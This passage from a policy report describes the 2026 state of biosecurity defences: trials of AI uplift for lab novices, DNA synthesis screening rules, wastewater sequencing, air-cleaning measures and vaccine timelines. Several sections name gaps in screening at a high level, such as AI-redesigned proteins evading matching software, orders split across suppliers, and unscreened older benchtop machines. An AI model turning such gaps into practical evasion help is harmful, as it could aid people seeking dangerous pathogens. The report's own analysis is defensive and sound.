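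The interval is so wide because few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. They calculated that if the models really doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from about 7 to about 12 per cent, their trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. The trial is better evidence against a large effect, such as the jump from 12 to 27 per cent that a panel of specialists and forecasters had predicted.

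Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that novices needed to watch somebody do the work. But the models also made frequent errors, according to a SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations reported in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues saw the models suggest wrong DNA sequences and reagents. These errors make the trial a less reliable guide to the future. A better model would not help novices much if they failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, but developers can fix bad advice.

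Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because users will get better at asking for help and developers will connect models to laboratory tools. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have already connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients for making a protein and cut the ingredient cost from $698 to $422 a gram, according to the Hindustan Times article *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

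The trial also did not test whether participants could obtain DNA, the step that DNA controls try to make harder. Hong and colleagues gave everyone an equipped laboratory, cells and ready-made DNA, and divided the project into separate tasks. An attacker would have to find a laboratory, obtain the genetic material and make all the steps work together. The nine people who completed the central tasks did not show that they could do that. But five of them managed the bench work without AI, so lack of skill will not stop every novice who has the right materials.

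### What happens to an order

*Synthesis screening* means checking orders for custom DNA or RNA, and the people who place them, before anything is made. The customer sends the supplier a text file with one letter for each *nucleotide*, or base, in the molecule. The supplier's software compares these letters with databases of known pathogens and toxins to find any *sequence of concern*, a stretch that could contribute to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

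The software needs a rule for what counts as a match. US government guidance from 2010 used a "Best Match" rule, which considered only the closest match in a large public database. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members screen voluntarily, instead had a person review every match, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The government's rule was easier to apply consistently and needed fewer staff and less judgement, but it could miss a worrying match further down the list.

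Vaccine researchers need parts of pathogens too, so a match does not mean that the customer is dangerous. The supplier therefore checks who placed the order. Under guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the customer should belong to a legitimate institution and have a legitimate need for the material, and the institution should have proper legal standing and a reason to use synthetic DNA. Staff then decide whether to fill, delay or refuse the order. The supplier keeps a record, which could help investigators trace material after an incident. It may also report a suspicious request to the authorities.

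These checks on people matter because dangerous orders are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers receive a million orders, ten of them malicious, and the software catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Staff would then have to clear about 10,000 harmless orders to find the ten malicious ones. A more sensitive program would catch more disguised threats but would also flag more harmless orders.

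Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that deciding who has a good reason to buy a sequence of concern can involve subjective judgement. He wants standards that an outsider could audit. But even with good standards, sellers would struggle to stop an insider, because a scientist with a real job at a respected institute would pass most of the tests.

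### From resemblance to function

Comparing an order with a database works when the threat resembles an entry in it. But proteins with different sequences can do the same job, and AI design tools are good at proposing such sequences. A toxin redesigned this way might keep its effect while no longer matching anything in the database.

A study led by Microsoft and published in *Science* in October 2025 tested this possibility on computers. The researchers used AI to redesign proteins and ran the results through the screening software that suppliers use. Some of the redesigned sequences passed as harmless. The researchers did not show that the redesigned proteins would have been dangerous, so the study is evidence of a gap in the software, not of a new weapon. They set a good example by telling the screening companies about the gap first. According to the Hindustan Times, the companies wrote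 and distributed fixes before the study appeared.

In November 2026 the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, a leading supporter of screening, warned that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without further patches. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that Sentinel is supporting new screening algorithms in response. Screening software therefore needs funding for regular updates for as long as people use it, much as antivirus software does.

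A more lasting remedy is to screen for what a sequence would do instead of what it looks like. This is harder because the software has to predict a protein's effect, and a wrong prediction either lets a threat through or delays research. US rules set a deadline of 13 October 2026 for a change of this kind. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in the legal news service Law360 that the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to make the standard workable.

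Another weakness is that each piece of DNA is checked separately, since pieces that look harmless alone may be worrying together. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have developed a program called GED that assesses an order as a whole by estimating how hard it would be to assemble the pieces into a known toxin sequence. Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp* reports that GED caught every disguised sequence in the researchers' test data with no false alarms. This is encouraging, but real orders are more varied than the developers' own data. The program also examines one order at a time, so it cannot take into account what the same customer has bought elsewhere.

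### How US screening rules developed

Scientists assembled poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the history of screening as a series of reactions by government and industry, in which companies had screening software by the mid-2000s and government guidance followed. Until 2024 the guidance was voluntary, including the revised version that the health department announced in the Federal Register (2023).

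In April 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* as part of President Biden's executive order on AI. As a condition of funding, scientists who received federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could show that they screened by publishing a statement.

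In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for penalties and for steps to cover organisations without federal funding, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains. The replacement came 15 months after the August 2025 deadline.

### The policy of 5 November 2026

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening is stricter than the framework it replaces. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from approved suppliers. The same rule covers *benchtop synthesisers*, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the requirements in detail.

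To be approved, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| What suppliers screen | Each 200-nucleotide stretch, with changes due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
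| Evidence of screening | The supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the software and tests suppliers |
| Benchtop machines | Makers to build in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that verified screening software has not authorised |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | The companies that run the screening also report them directly to federal authorities |

The figures for 2024 come from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's compliance guides (2025) and its *Manufacturers* (2024).

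The 50-nucleotide threshold catches much shorter orders, but it also makes false alarms more likely because harmless organisms share many short stretches of DNA with their dangerous relatives. These matches are not due to chance, since there are about 10³⁰ possible sequences of 50 nucleotides (4⁵⁰). A longer match makes it easier for the supplier to identify where the sequence came from.

The rule for benchtop machines closes a gap, because a laboratory that makes its own DNA never sends an order that a supplier could refuse. The machines may work offline only to a limited extent and under conditions that NIST has verified.

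A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. That gives universities a strong reason to monitor what their laboratories buy. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects the policy to create a lot of extra work for biosafety staff, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*.

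The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so that they apply in full from October 2027. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them, verify the software, and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. Its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but says that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. Suppliers cannot qualify until NIST has verified software for them to use, so a delay at NIST would hold up everything else.

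### Why suppliers ask for regulation

DNA companies are among the strongest supporters of a screening law that would bind them all. Gammack explains that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a competitor that skips it may win the business.

Suppose screening adds 4 dollars to an order that otherwise costs 100. A supplier that doesn't screen can charge 102 and take customers from one that has to charge 104. If a law makes both screen, both pay the 4 dollars and the supplier that didn't screen before loses its advantage. Any company is better off under that law than as the only one that screens. The new federal policy gives only part of this benefit, because a supplier with no federally funded customers can still avoid the cost.

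The companies' interest in regulation makes its details worth checking, but doesn't justify dismissing it. Established firms already have screening staff and software, so strict rules cost them less than they would cost a newcomer. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, among the risks. Published standards and low-cost software would reduce that risk. The nonprofit IBBIS already offers suppliers a baseline screening tool, the Common Mechanism.

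The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want a law requiring screening and record-keeping. On 3 June 2026 they signed an open letter asking Congress for one, together with biologists, former officials and leaders of DNA companies (GEN, *Open Letter*, 2026; FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the letter presents screening as one of the most effective and least restrictive biosecurity measures available. The work would fall on DNA companies and not on AI developers, but that does not make the executives wrong, and leaders of DNA companies also signed the letter.

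### The bills in Congress and California

The main Senate proposal is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Republican Tom Cotton introduced with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis companies to screen their orders and customers. It would also set up a NIST programme to test biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill covers every supplier selling to US customers and provides for audits and simulated attacks on the screening.

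A House bill on DNA synthesis security, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as before the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to combine the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

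Until Congress passes a law, a president could weaken or withdraw the November policy without a vote, as Trump did with Biden's framework. A law would be harder to undo and could also cover buyers who take no federal money.

California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state. Gammack credits California for acting but would prefer a single national standard, because suppliers would struggle to follow differing state rules and customers could easily avoid them.

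### Rules in other countries

DNA is light and easy to post, so controlling a country's own suppliers doesn't stop people ordering it from abroad. Hopkins compares the US effort with initiatives in the UK, the EU and New Zealand.

ChinaTalk reports that China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis companies but no compulsory national screening system. Two of the largest suppliers with links to China, BGI and GenScript, belong to the voluntary international consortium. Parts of China's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for screening, but nobody has turned them into a clear requirement. ChinaTalk argues that the Chinese government has even more reason to act than the US, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and release them with weaker safeguards.

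ChinaTalk therefore proposes putting screening on the agenda of the AI talks between the two countries. A country that checks its own suppliers makes itself safer even if its rival does nothing, whereas an agreement to limit AI models would require each side to trust the other not to cheat. Each government could start alone and show the other what it had done. This is a persuasive argument that China might agree to screen, though a supplier would still need a reason to check foreign orders as carefully as domestic ones.

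Hopkins suggests that many foreign companies would screen without any treaty if they had to do so to sell in the US. This would work best on large exporters, because a small company that sells only in its own region would have little to lose by ignoring US rules.

### How many suppliers have to take part

Firms with roughly 80 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity already screen orders, according to ChinaTalk. That share is a poor measure of protection, because an attacker needs only one supplier that will accept the order, and the remaining 20 per cent of capacity may be spread over many small companies.

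Sentinel's goals for 2030 deal with this more directly. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of *companies* that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. They also want to keep outsiders unsure which suppliers might let a bad order through, and to keep DNA cheap and easy to buy for honest customers.

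Screening is more likely to catch attackers who do not know which suppliers screen. Suppose that 80 per cent of suppliers screen, and that 90 per cent of those would recognise a given sequence. Someone who chose a supplier at random would then have a 72 per cent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9). Three such attempts would trigger at least one alarm about 98 per cent of the time, so reporting alarms to the police may deter people more than refusing the orders does. But these figures do not apply to attackers who know which suppliers do not screen, because they can order from those. Keeping the names of screening suppliers secret is also hard to combine with certification, because honest researchers need to know which suppliers are approved.

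### Gaps that the November policy leaves

The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, so it would probably not cover a lone attacker. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will find it simpler to screen every customer. This is plausible for a supplier that serves both federally funded customers and others, since running one system costs less than running two, but nothing requires it to do so. The policy "encourages" wider screening but does not specify how the government will bring it about.

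Esvelt also points out that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that no supplier sees all of it. The 50-nucleotide threshold makes this harder than the old rule did, and software such as GED could help within one order, but neither lets suppliers see one another's sales. Monrad and colleagues concede that recent scientific advances mean screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and they are working on ways to screen still shorter pieces. Reporting flagged orders directly to federal authorities, as the November policy requires, could help investigators connect suspicious orders if at least some of the pieces are flagged.

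Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, adds that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, and laboratories already own many older machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older ones but does not require it. ChinaTalk replies that these machines are far from able to print a pathogen, and that cost and the length of DNA that people can make limit other ways around screening. That is a fair answer for now, but it depends on the technology improving slowly. Monrad and colleagues consider secure benchtop machines necessary to their plan and say that, as far as they can tell, nobody is working on the problem full-time.

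Supporters also have to show that screening is worth the burden it puts on honest researchers. ChinaTalk argues that screening hardly slows biotechnology, because ordering DNA takes days and developing a drug takes years. It cites an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, that every pound spent on screening in the UK would avert £3.50 in losses. Any such estimate depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how often screening would prevent one, because nobody has good data on either. But the burden is small enough that screening does not have to prevent many disasters to be worthwhile.

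Gronvall's broadest objection is that an attacker may not need synthetic DNA. There are many other ways to alter genetic material, and pathogens exist in nature and in laboratory collections. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the US, five of whom died. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would not have had to order any DNA, so even a perfect screening system would not have prevented the attack.

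Sentinel is starting a programme for some of these other routes, beginning with companies that do laboratory work for hire, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens and *plasmids*, small loops of DNA that researchers use to carry genes. Each of these businesses would need its own checks on customers, and few have had as much practice as the DNA companies. Sentinel also wants better ways to report warning signs to the police, since a customer refused by one company may try another. Monrad and colleagues write that they would give synthesis screening a lower priority if it proved less robust than they had hoped, an unusual statement from a campaign's main funder. Gronvall considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate.

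## Whether an outbreak can be caught and contained

Once a pathogen is spreading, somebody has to notice the new disease, slow its spread, and produce vaccines and treatments, whatever help its maker had. Health agencies would have to do the same for a virus that came from bats or birds, so money spent on these defences is useful even if no attack ever comes.

### Reading everything in a sample

Most tests for infection look for a pathogen chosen in advance. A PCR test, the usual kind, uses short probes that stick only to that pathogen's genetic material, so it can miss a new pathogen. *Metagenomic sequencing* instead reads fragments of all the DNA and RNA in a sample, and software works out which organism each fragment, or *read*, came from.

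The software can also flag a read that shows signs of genetic engineering. SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes one such case, an engineered cytomegalovirus found in wastewater. The virus was harmless and came from vaccine research at one of the sampled locations.

Wastewater is attractive because one sample can cover a whole city. *Sequencing Swabs* gives the example of Greater Boston, where a single sample represents three million people. But sewage is full of bacteria, and the virus is a tiny part of the mixture. If a laboratory sequences *n* reads and the pathogen makes up a share *a* of the genetic material, it should expect *n* × *a* reads from the pathogen. The share grows with the number of people infected, so a laboratory that wants to detect an outbreak earlier, when the share is smaller, has to pay for more reads.

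In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated the share of sequencing reads that would come from each of 11 viruses. They belonged to or worked with the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which is now SecureBio's detection division. They combined data from four wastewater studies with estimates of how many people had each infection at the time. They predict that in a week when 1 per cent of the population catches Covid, the virus would make up between 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ of the reads, depending on which study's results they use.

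SecureBio's wastewater network typically sequences about a billion pairs of reads per sample. Counting each pair as one read, a sample from that week would contain between 0.4 and 240 reads of the virus. Grimm and colleagues considered alarms with thresholds of 10 to 1,000 reads. Even the most sensitive of these would need 26 such samples at the low end of the virus range, though one would be enough at the high end.

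That is a 600-fold difference for the same virus at the same level of infection. Grimm and colleagues attribute it to factors such as laboratory methods and the local sewers, so improving the method could save far more than any likely fall in the price of sequencing. Influenza is even harder to detect. Influenza A did not appear in any of the ordinary samples. The observatory has estimated that it would take three full runs a week on one of the largest sequencing machines to detect a virus shed like influenza A before about 2 per cent of people (60,000 in Greater Boston) had caught it.

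Laboratories can make known viruses easier to find by first using probes to pull their genetic material out of the sample. Grimm and colleagues looked at the yearly cost of detecting a virus like the one that causes Covid before 0.01 per cent of people had caught it, and found that this method cut the cost by a factor of 24 to 29. But the method may make unknown pathogens harder to find, which is a serious drawback if the concern is an engineered pathogen.

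Another remedy is to collect samples that contain less material other than the virus. Nasal swabs hold far less bacterial material than city sewage, and many respiratory viruses are easy to find in them, according to SecureBio's *Piloting a promising approach to pathogen early warning*. Wastewater from aircraft may also be better than city sewage. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) explains that how much other microbes obscure the viruses can affect detection more than which people are sampled.

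The think tank IFP has proposed a US detection system that relies largely on monitoring travellers. Swabbing passengers at 20 airports would cost 44 million dollars and detect a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it. Sampling aircraft wastewater at six airports would cost 10 million dollars and detect the pathogen before 0.04 per cent had caught it. Both percentages come from simulations and refer only to air travellers, who may catch a new disease earlier or later than other people.

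### The network in 2026

SecureBio and university laboratories run CASPER, a wastewater monitoring network. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the USA* (2026) describes 1,206 samples that the network collected from 27 sites between December 2023 and December 2025. In a March update, SecureBio (2026) reported that the network had published 1.3 trillion sequencing reads and detected measles 21 times. The first detection came from a single infected person in an area of more than a million people.

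This is impressive, but nobody knows how many infections the network missed. SecureBio acknowledges this, and says that to find out, it would have to check how many of the areas it monitors had measles cases that never showed up in the samples. Measles is also a known virus, which makes it easier to recognise than a new one.

The network is slow but getting faster. For that first measles detection, workers took the sample on 14 September 2025 and analysis detected the virus 19 days later, on 3 October, according to the infectious disease news service CIDRAP. By March 2026 the fastest turnaround was seven days. SecureBio had also collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston, three-quarters of them in the latest respiratory season.

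AI models already help with the analysis. The software had begun to flag more suspicious reads than SecureBio's experts could check, so the organisation gave frontier models the flagged reads, a search tool and written criteria. The models handle the clear cases, which has cut the experts' workload by about 80 per cent. SecureBio reported this figure itself, but it is a measured result from a working system.

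Older, targeted tests are cheaper and cover many more places, but they can miss some strains of a virus, as two unrelated measles cases in Wisconsin showed in February 2026. *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance* reports that the state's laboratory found the virus in one town's wastewater on 5 February and heard about the patient later the same day. The test missed the second case. That patient had a strain behind 5 to 10 per cent of US measles cases in 2025, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA), and officials had to change the laboratory procedure to detect it better. Such a test is a weak defence against a virus that somebody has altered, since it can miss a common strain of one that doctors have known for centuries.

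### What early warning buys

If cases double every *d* days, starting the response *t* days earlier cuts the number of infections at the start by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). With a doubling time of four days, starting three weeks earlier avoids 5.25 doublings, which cuts infections by a factor of about 38. Instead of 3,800 cases, contact tracers would face 100, which a city health department might manage.

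The same formula helps with deciding what to buy. Ten times as much sequencing lets a laboratory detect a pathogen when a tenth as many people have it, which is about 13 days earlier if infections double every four days. Faster handling also helps. SecureBio hopes eventually to cut its best time from sample to result from seven days to three, which would gain as much time as doubling the sequencing. If infections doubled every two weeks instead, ten times as much sequencing would gain 46 days, because infections would take that long to grow tenfold.

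Early warning helps only if somebody acts on it. A mayor who spends three weeks deciding whether to believe a laboratory loses the whole 38-fold advantage. The first signal of a new pathogen may be a few unusual sequencing reads from one treatment plant, and nobody will close a city on that evidence. Health departments can prepare by agreeing in advance what they will do at each level of evidence, such as when to sample nearby sites or issue respirators to hospital staff.

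In *The Case for Sustaining Wastewater Surveillance Capabilities in the U.S.*, RAND researchers Nascimento de Lima, Williams and colleagues (2025) estimate that a national wastewater monitoring system could bring net benefits of nearly 1,500 dollars a person in the first year of a pandemic like Covid. Multiplying this figure by the chance of such a pandemic gives the expected benefit. Even at a 1 per cent chance a year, that is about 15 dollars a person each year, or about 5 billion dollars for the United States.

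### Respirators, filters and far-ultraviolet light

An airborne virus has to travel from one person's lungs to another's, and several methods can stop it on the way, even if nobody knows which virus it is.

A *respirator* is a mask that seals against the face and filters the air the wearer breathes in. The US standard for the common N95 type requires the material to stop at least 95 per cent of very fine test particles. People wear respirators badly or take them off, so comfort and habit matter more than small improvements in filtration. Someone who wears a perfectly fitted N95 for half of their exposure to a virus avoids about 48 per cent of it. A perfect filter would raise this only to 50 per cent, whereas wearing the N95 for nine-tenths of the exposure would raise it to 86 per cent.

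Field results for masks are much weaker than laboratory ones. In *Impact of community masking on COVID-19*, Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 600 villages in Bangladesh to receive free masks and encouragement to wear them, or neither. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 per cent, and symptomatic infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 per cent, though the confidence interval only just excluded no effect. The masks were cloth and surgical ones, which leak around the edges, and most villagers still did not wear them properly. The trial is therefore weak evidence about how well good respirators would protect nurses or power-station staff during a frightening epidemic, but it gives reason not to assume that delivering masks to households would stop one.

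Cleaning the air requires less of people. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of virus in the air is inversely proportional to the rate at which clean air replaces the room's air. If ventilation replaces the air twice an hour, adding a portable filter equivalent to four more changes an hour cuts the concentration to a third. A second filter of the same size would cut it only to a fifth of the original level. Portable filters typically cost a few hundred dollars and also remove smoke and pollen, so a school has a reason to run them even when there is no outbreak. They do much less for two people talking face to face, because one breathes in the other's breath before the filter can clean it.

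*Far-ultraviolet light* could disinfect the air in a room while people are in it. Ordinary germicidal lamps damage skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-ultraviolet light has a shorter wavelength, usually 222 nanometres, and the outermost layer of skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (2022), Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues continuously sprayed bacteria into a room-sized chamber and found that far-ultraviolet lamps cut the number of live bacteria in the air by 98 per cent. Ventilation would have needed another 184 air changes an hour to do the same.

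Far-ultraviolet light looks like the most promising of these technologies, but also the least ready. In an empty chamber, the lamps cleaned the air as well as a rate of ventilation that no ordinary building has, which explains the enthusiasm. But that test used only one species of bacterium, and researchers most need to know whether fewer people fall ill in an office or a care home with the lamps. They also need more evidence on the effects of years of daily exposure, particularly on the eyes. The lamps produce some ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals indoors, so a badly ventilated room may need a filter or more fresh air as well.

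### How many measures it takes

An epidemic grows if the *reproduction number*, *R*, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, and shrinks if it is below 1. The table follows an outbreak from 100 cases through ten rounds of infection, ignoring immunity. It assumes that several independent measures each cut transmission by 40 per cent, and that without them each case infects three others.

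| Measures | *R* | New cases in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| One | 1.8 | 36,000 |
| Two | 1.08 | 216 |
| Three | 0.65 | 1 |

With two measures in place, the epidemic still grows, but slowly enough that hospitals could cope and researchers would gain months. Adding the third makes it die out. A measure that looks disappointing in a trial can therefore be well worth having when combined with others.

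This result depends heavily on the measures being independent. Respirators and office filters protect people at work and on trains, but not at home. If 30 per cent of transmission happens at home, where nobody uses any of the three measures, *R* falls only to 3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6³), which is 1.35, and the outbreak keeps growing. Even perfect protection everywhere else would leave *R* at 0.9. Health agencies would also have to reduce transmission at home, perhaps by offering infected people somewhere else to stay or giving their families a filter.

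### Vaccines in a hundred days

Researchers published the genome of the Covid virus on 11 January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine 326 days later, on 2 December. Every earlier vaccine against a new disease had taken far longer. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to 100 days. The target runs from identifying a threat to having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Rosalind Biodefense to Expand AI Use in Pandemic Preparedness*.

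An outbreak can still grow very large in a hundred days. Cases that double every four days would double 25 times, so one case could become 33 million if nothing slowed the spread. If respirators and clean air stretched the doubling time to 20 days, one case would become 32. Even with a fast vaccine, these physical barriers are needed to slow the outbreak until the vaccine arrives.

Manufacturers then have to make the doses. At a billion a month, making two for each of eight billion people would take 16 months. Factories need time to switch to a new product, and they need vials, raw materials and trained staff, all of which ran short at some point during the Covid pandemic. Governments can pay manufacturers to maintain spare capacity, but it is hard to keep paying for an idle factory after ten years without a pandemic.

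Treatments that work against many pathogens, such as the broad-spectrum antivirals on Toner's list, would avoid part of the delay because companies could test and stockpile them before an outbreak. But viruses share few weaknesses. Remdesivir, which doctors had already tried against Ebola, was ready early in the Covid pandemic, but large trials found at best a small effect on deaths. Such a drug could still protect the first nurses and laboratory workers who deal with an outbreak.

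### What Rosalind Biodefense has shown so far

In May 2026, OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme of vetted access to its biology model GPT-Rosalind, with a short list of initial partners. One of the first developers named was Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is building software to screen DNA orders by function. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is exploring how AI can help it choose and test medical treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to add the model to a protein engineering system, and CEPI gets access for its 100-day vaccine work, including on the Ebola outbreak then under way.

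The partners are respectable and their plans are sensible, but the announcement contains only plans. The Livermore programme's director said the tools "may help" strengthen the foundation for biodefense, and Fourth Eon's chief scientist said the company was excited to test the model. Neither claimed a new vaccine, a faster trial or a better detection rate. It would be unfair to expect such results on launch day, but governments should not count access to a model as protection until somebody has measured what it changed. In a simple comparison, two teams could work on the same problem, one with GPT-Rosalind and one without, and independent experts could judge how long each took to reach a candidate that worked in the laboratory.

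OpenAI seems to agree about the standard. Its June 2026 action plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, calls for measurements that separate promising demonstrations from validated progress. It also concedes that "Biology is physical", and that progress depends on laboratories, materials, manufacturing, clinics and trust. The plan mentions better respirators and clean-air technology only as things that AI "may also help" to develop, although countries can already order more respirators without using AI.

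### The attacker's choices

Pessimists think the attacker has the advantage. Unlike nature, a person could design a virus to get past a vaccine or choose the worst week of the winter to release it. A deliberate outbreak might also begin with many infections instead of one, which would reduce the time gained from early warning. The attacker's work is finished once the virus is released, but defenders then have to identify it and develop and manufacture a vaccine.

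Attackers can redesign a virus and choose when to release it, which is a serious problem for vaccines and drugs. Optimists reply that this matters much less for physical barriers. A filter removes particles of a certain size whatever they contain, so redesigning a virus to escape a vaccine doesn't help it get through a respirator. Hospitals can also install filters years before an attack, so the timing of the attack doesn't matter much.

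The reply is right about airborne diseases, which are the ones most likely to spread through a country before anyone can react. It does not cover diseases that spread by touch, in food or through insects, and respirators protect only people who have one and wear it. That an attacker can choose the disease is also a reason to maintain several kinds of detection. IFP wants to sequence samples from sick patients who test negative for the usual infections, which would catch a disease that makes people ill quickly. It also wants to sequence travellers' swabs and aircraft wastewater, which do not depend on anyone going to a doctor.

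On balance, the optimists have the better argument about what is possible. But almost every measure they list has to be in place before the outbreak, and the pessimists are more convincing about what governments have so far been willing to do.

### Budgets and stockpiles

The United States spent more than 500 million dollars on its national wastewater system between 2021 and 2024, according to Nascimento de Lima and colleagues. Particle News' *CDC studies find wastewater flags measles early as surveillance funding faces threat* reports that a White House budget proposal would cut the programme's yearly funding from about 125 million dollars to 25 million, though some members of Congress objected. The system covers more than 1,300 sites and 147 million people, mostly with targeted tests. The proposed cut of 100 million dollars a year equals the most that IFP's entire metagenomic system would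 cost.

European programmes are small. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) is spending £3 million over two years to extend PRISM to hospitals and transport hubs across England. PRISM is meant to detect both known and unknown pathogens. Switzerland monitored about 100 wastewater treatment plants during the Covid pandemic and now monitors ten, which serve 22 per cent of its people, according to Mediafax's *De la COVID-19 la următoarea pandemie*. Tanja Stadler, who leads the Swiss research, thinks tools for spotting unknown viruses could be ready in two to six years if the funding lasts.

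Dagens PS's *Från juli 2027 ska avloppet varna för nästa pandemi i Sverige* reports that Swedish law will require wastewater monitoring by the end of July 2027, at a cost to the state of less than half a krona per inhabitant a year. The Swedish health agency has also kept frozen samples since 2023. Once a new virus has been identified, scientists can use these samples to find out where it appeared first and how fast it grew, though the archive gives no early warning.

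Vaccine funding has become less certain too. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly 500 million dollars. The first authorised Covid vaccine used mRNA, and the technology's main advantage in an emergency is that developers can start work as soon as they have the virus's genetic sequence. The department said it would support other kinds of vaccine that it considered safer and more broadly effective. Even if it is right about those, giving up work on the fastest method makes a 100-day vaccine less likely.

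The US Strategic National Stockpile received about 980 million dollars for the 2025 financial year, which has to pay for antibiotics, smallpox vaccine and much else besides protective equipment. If ten million essential workers each used one disposable respirator a day for the 100 days until a vaccine arrived, they would need a billion respirators. At an assumed price of one dollar each, these would cost roughly the stockpile's whole budget for the year, and they would eventually expire. Reusable rubber respirators for the same workers, at an assumed 30 dollars each, would cost 300 million dollars plus replacement filters, and the workers could try them on and learn to use them before an outbreak.

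## Whether AI finds and removes software flaws faster than attackers use them

Software is easier to repair than the human body. Once programmers fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it on any machine that has the fix. If defenders fix flaws faster than attackers find them, software gets safer over time. AI models have made flaws much quicker to find, but fixing them still takes people, many of them volunteers.

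### From a suspected flaw to a tested fix

An AI system that repairs software usually works in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes one, which the company later renamed Codex Security. The system first reads all of a program's code and writes a *threat model*, a description of what the program has to protect. It then looks for mistakes that would defeat that protection, and checks each change as programmers make it.

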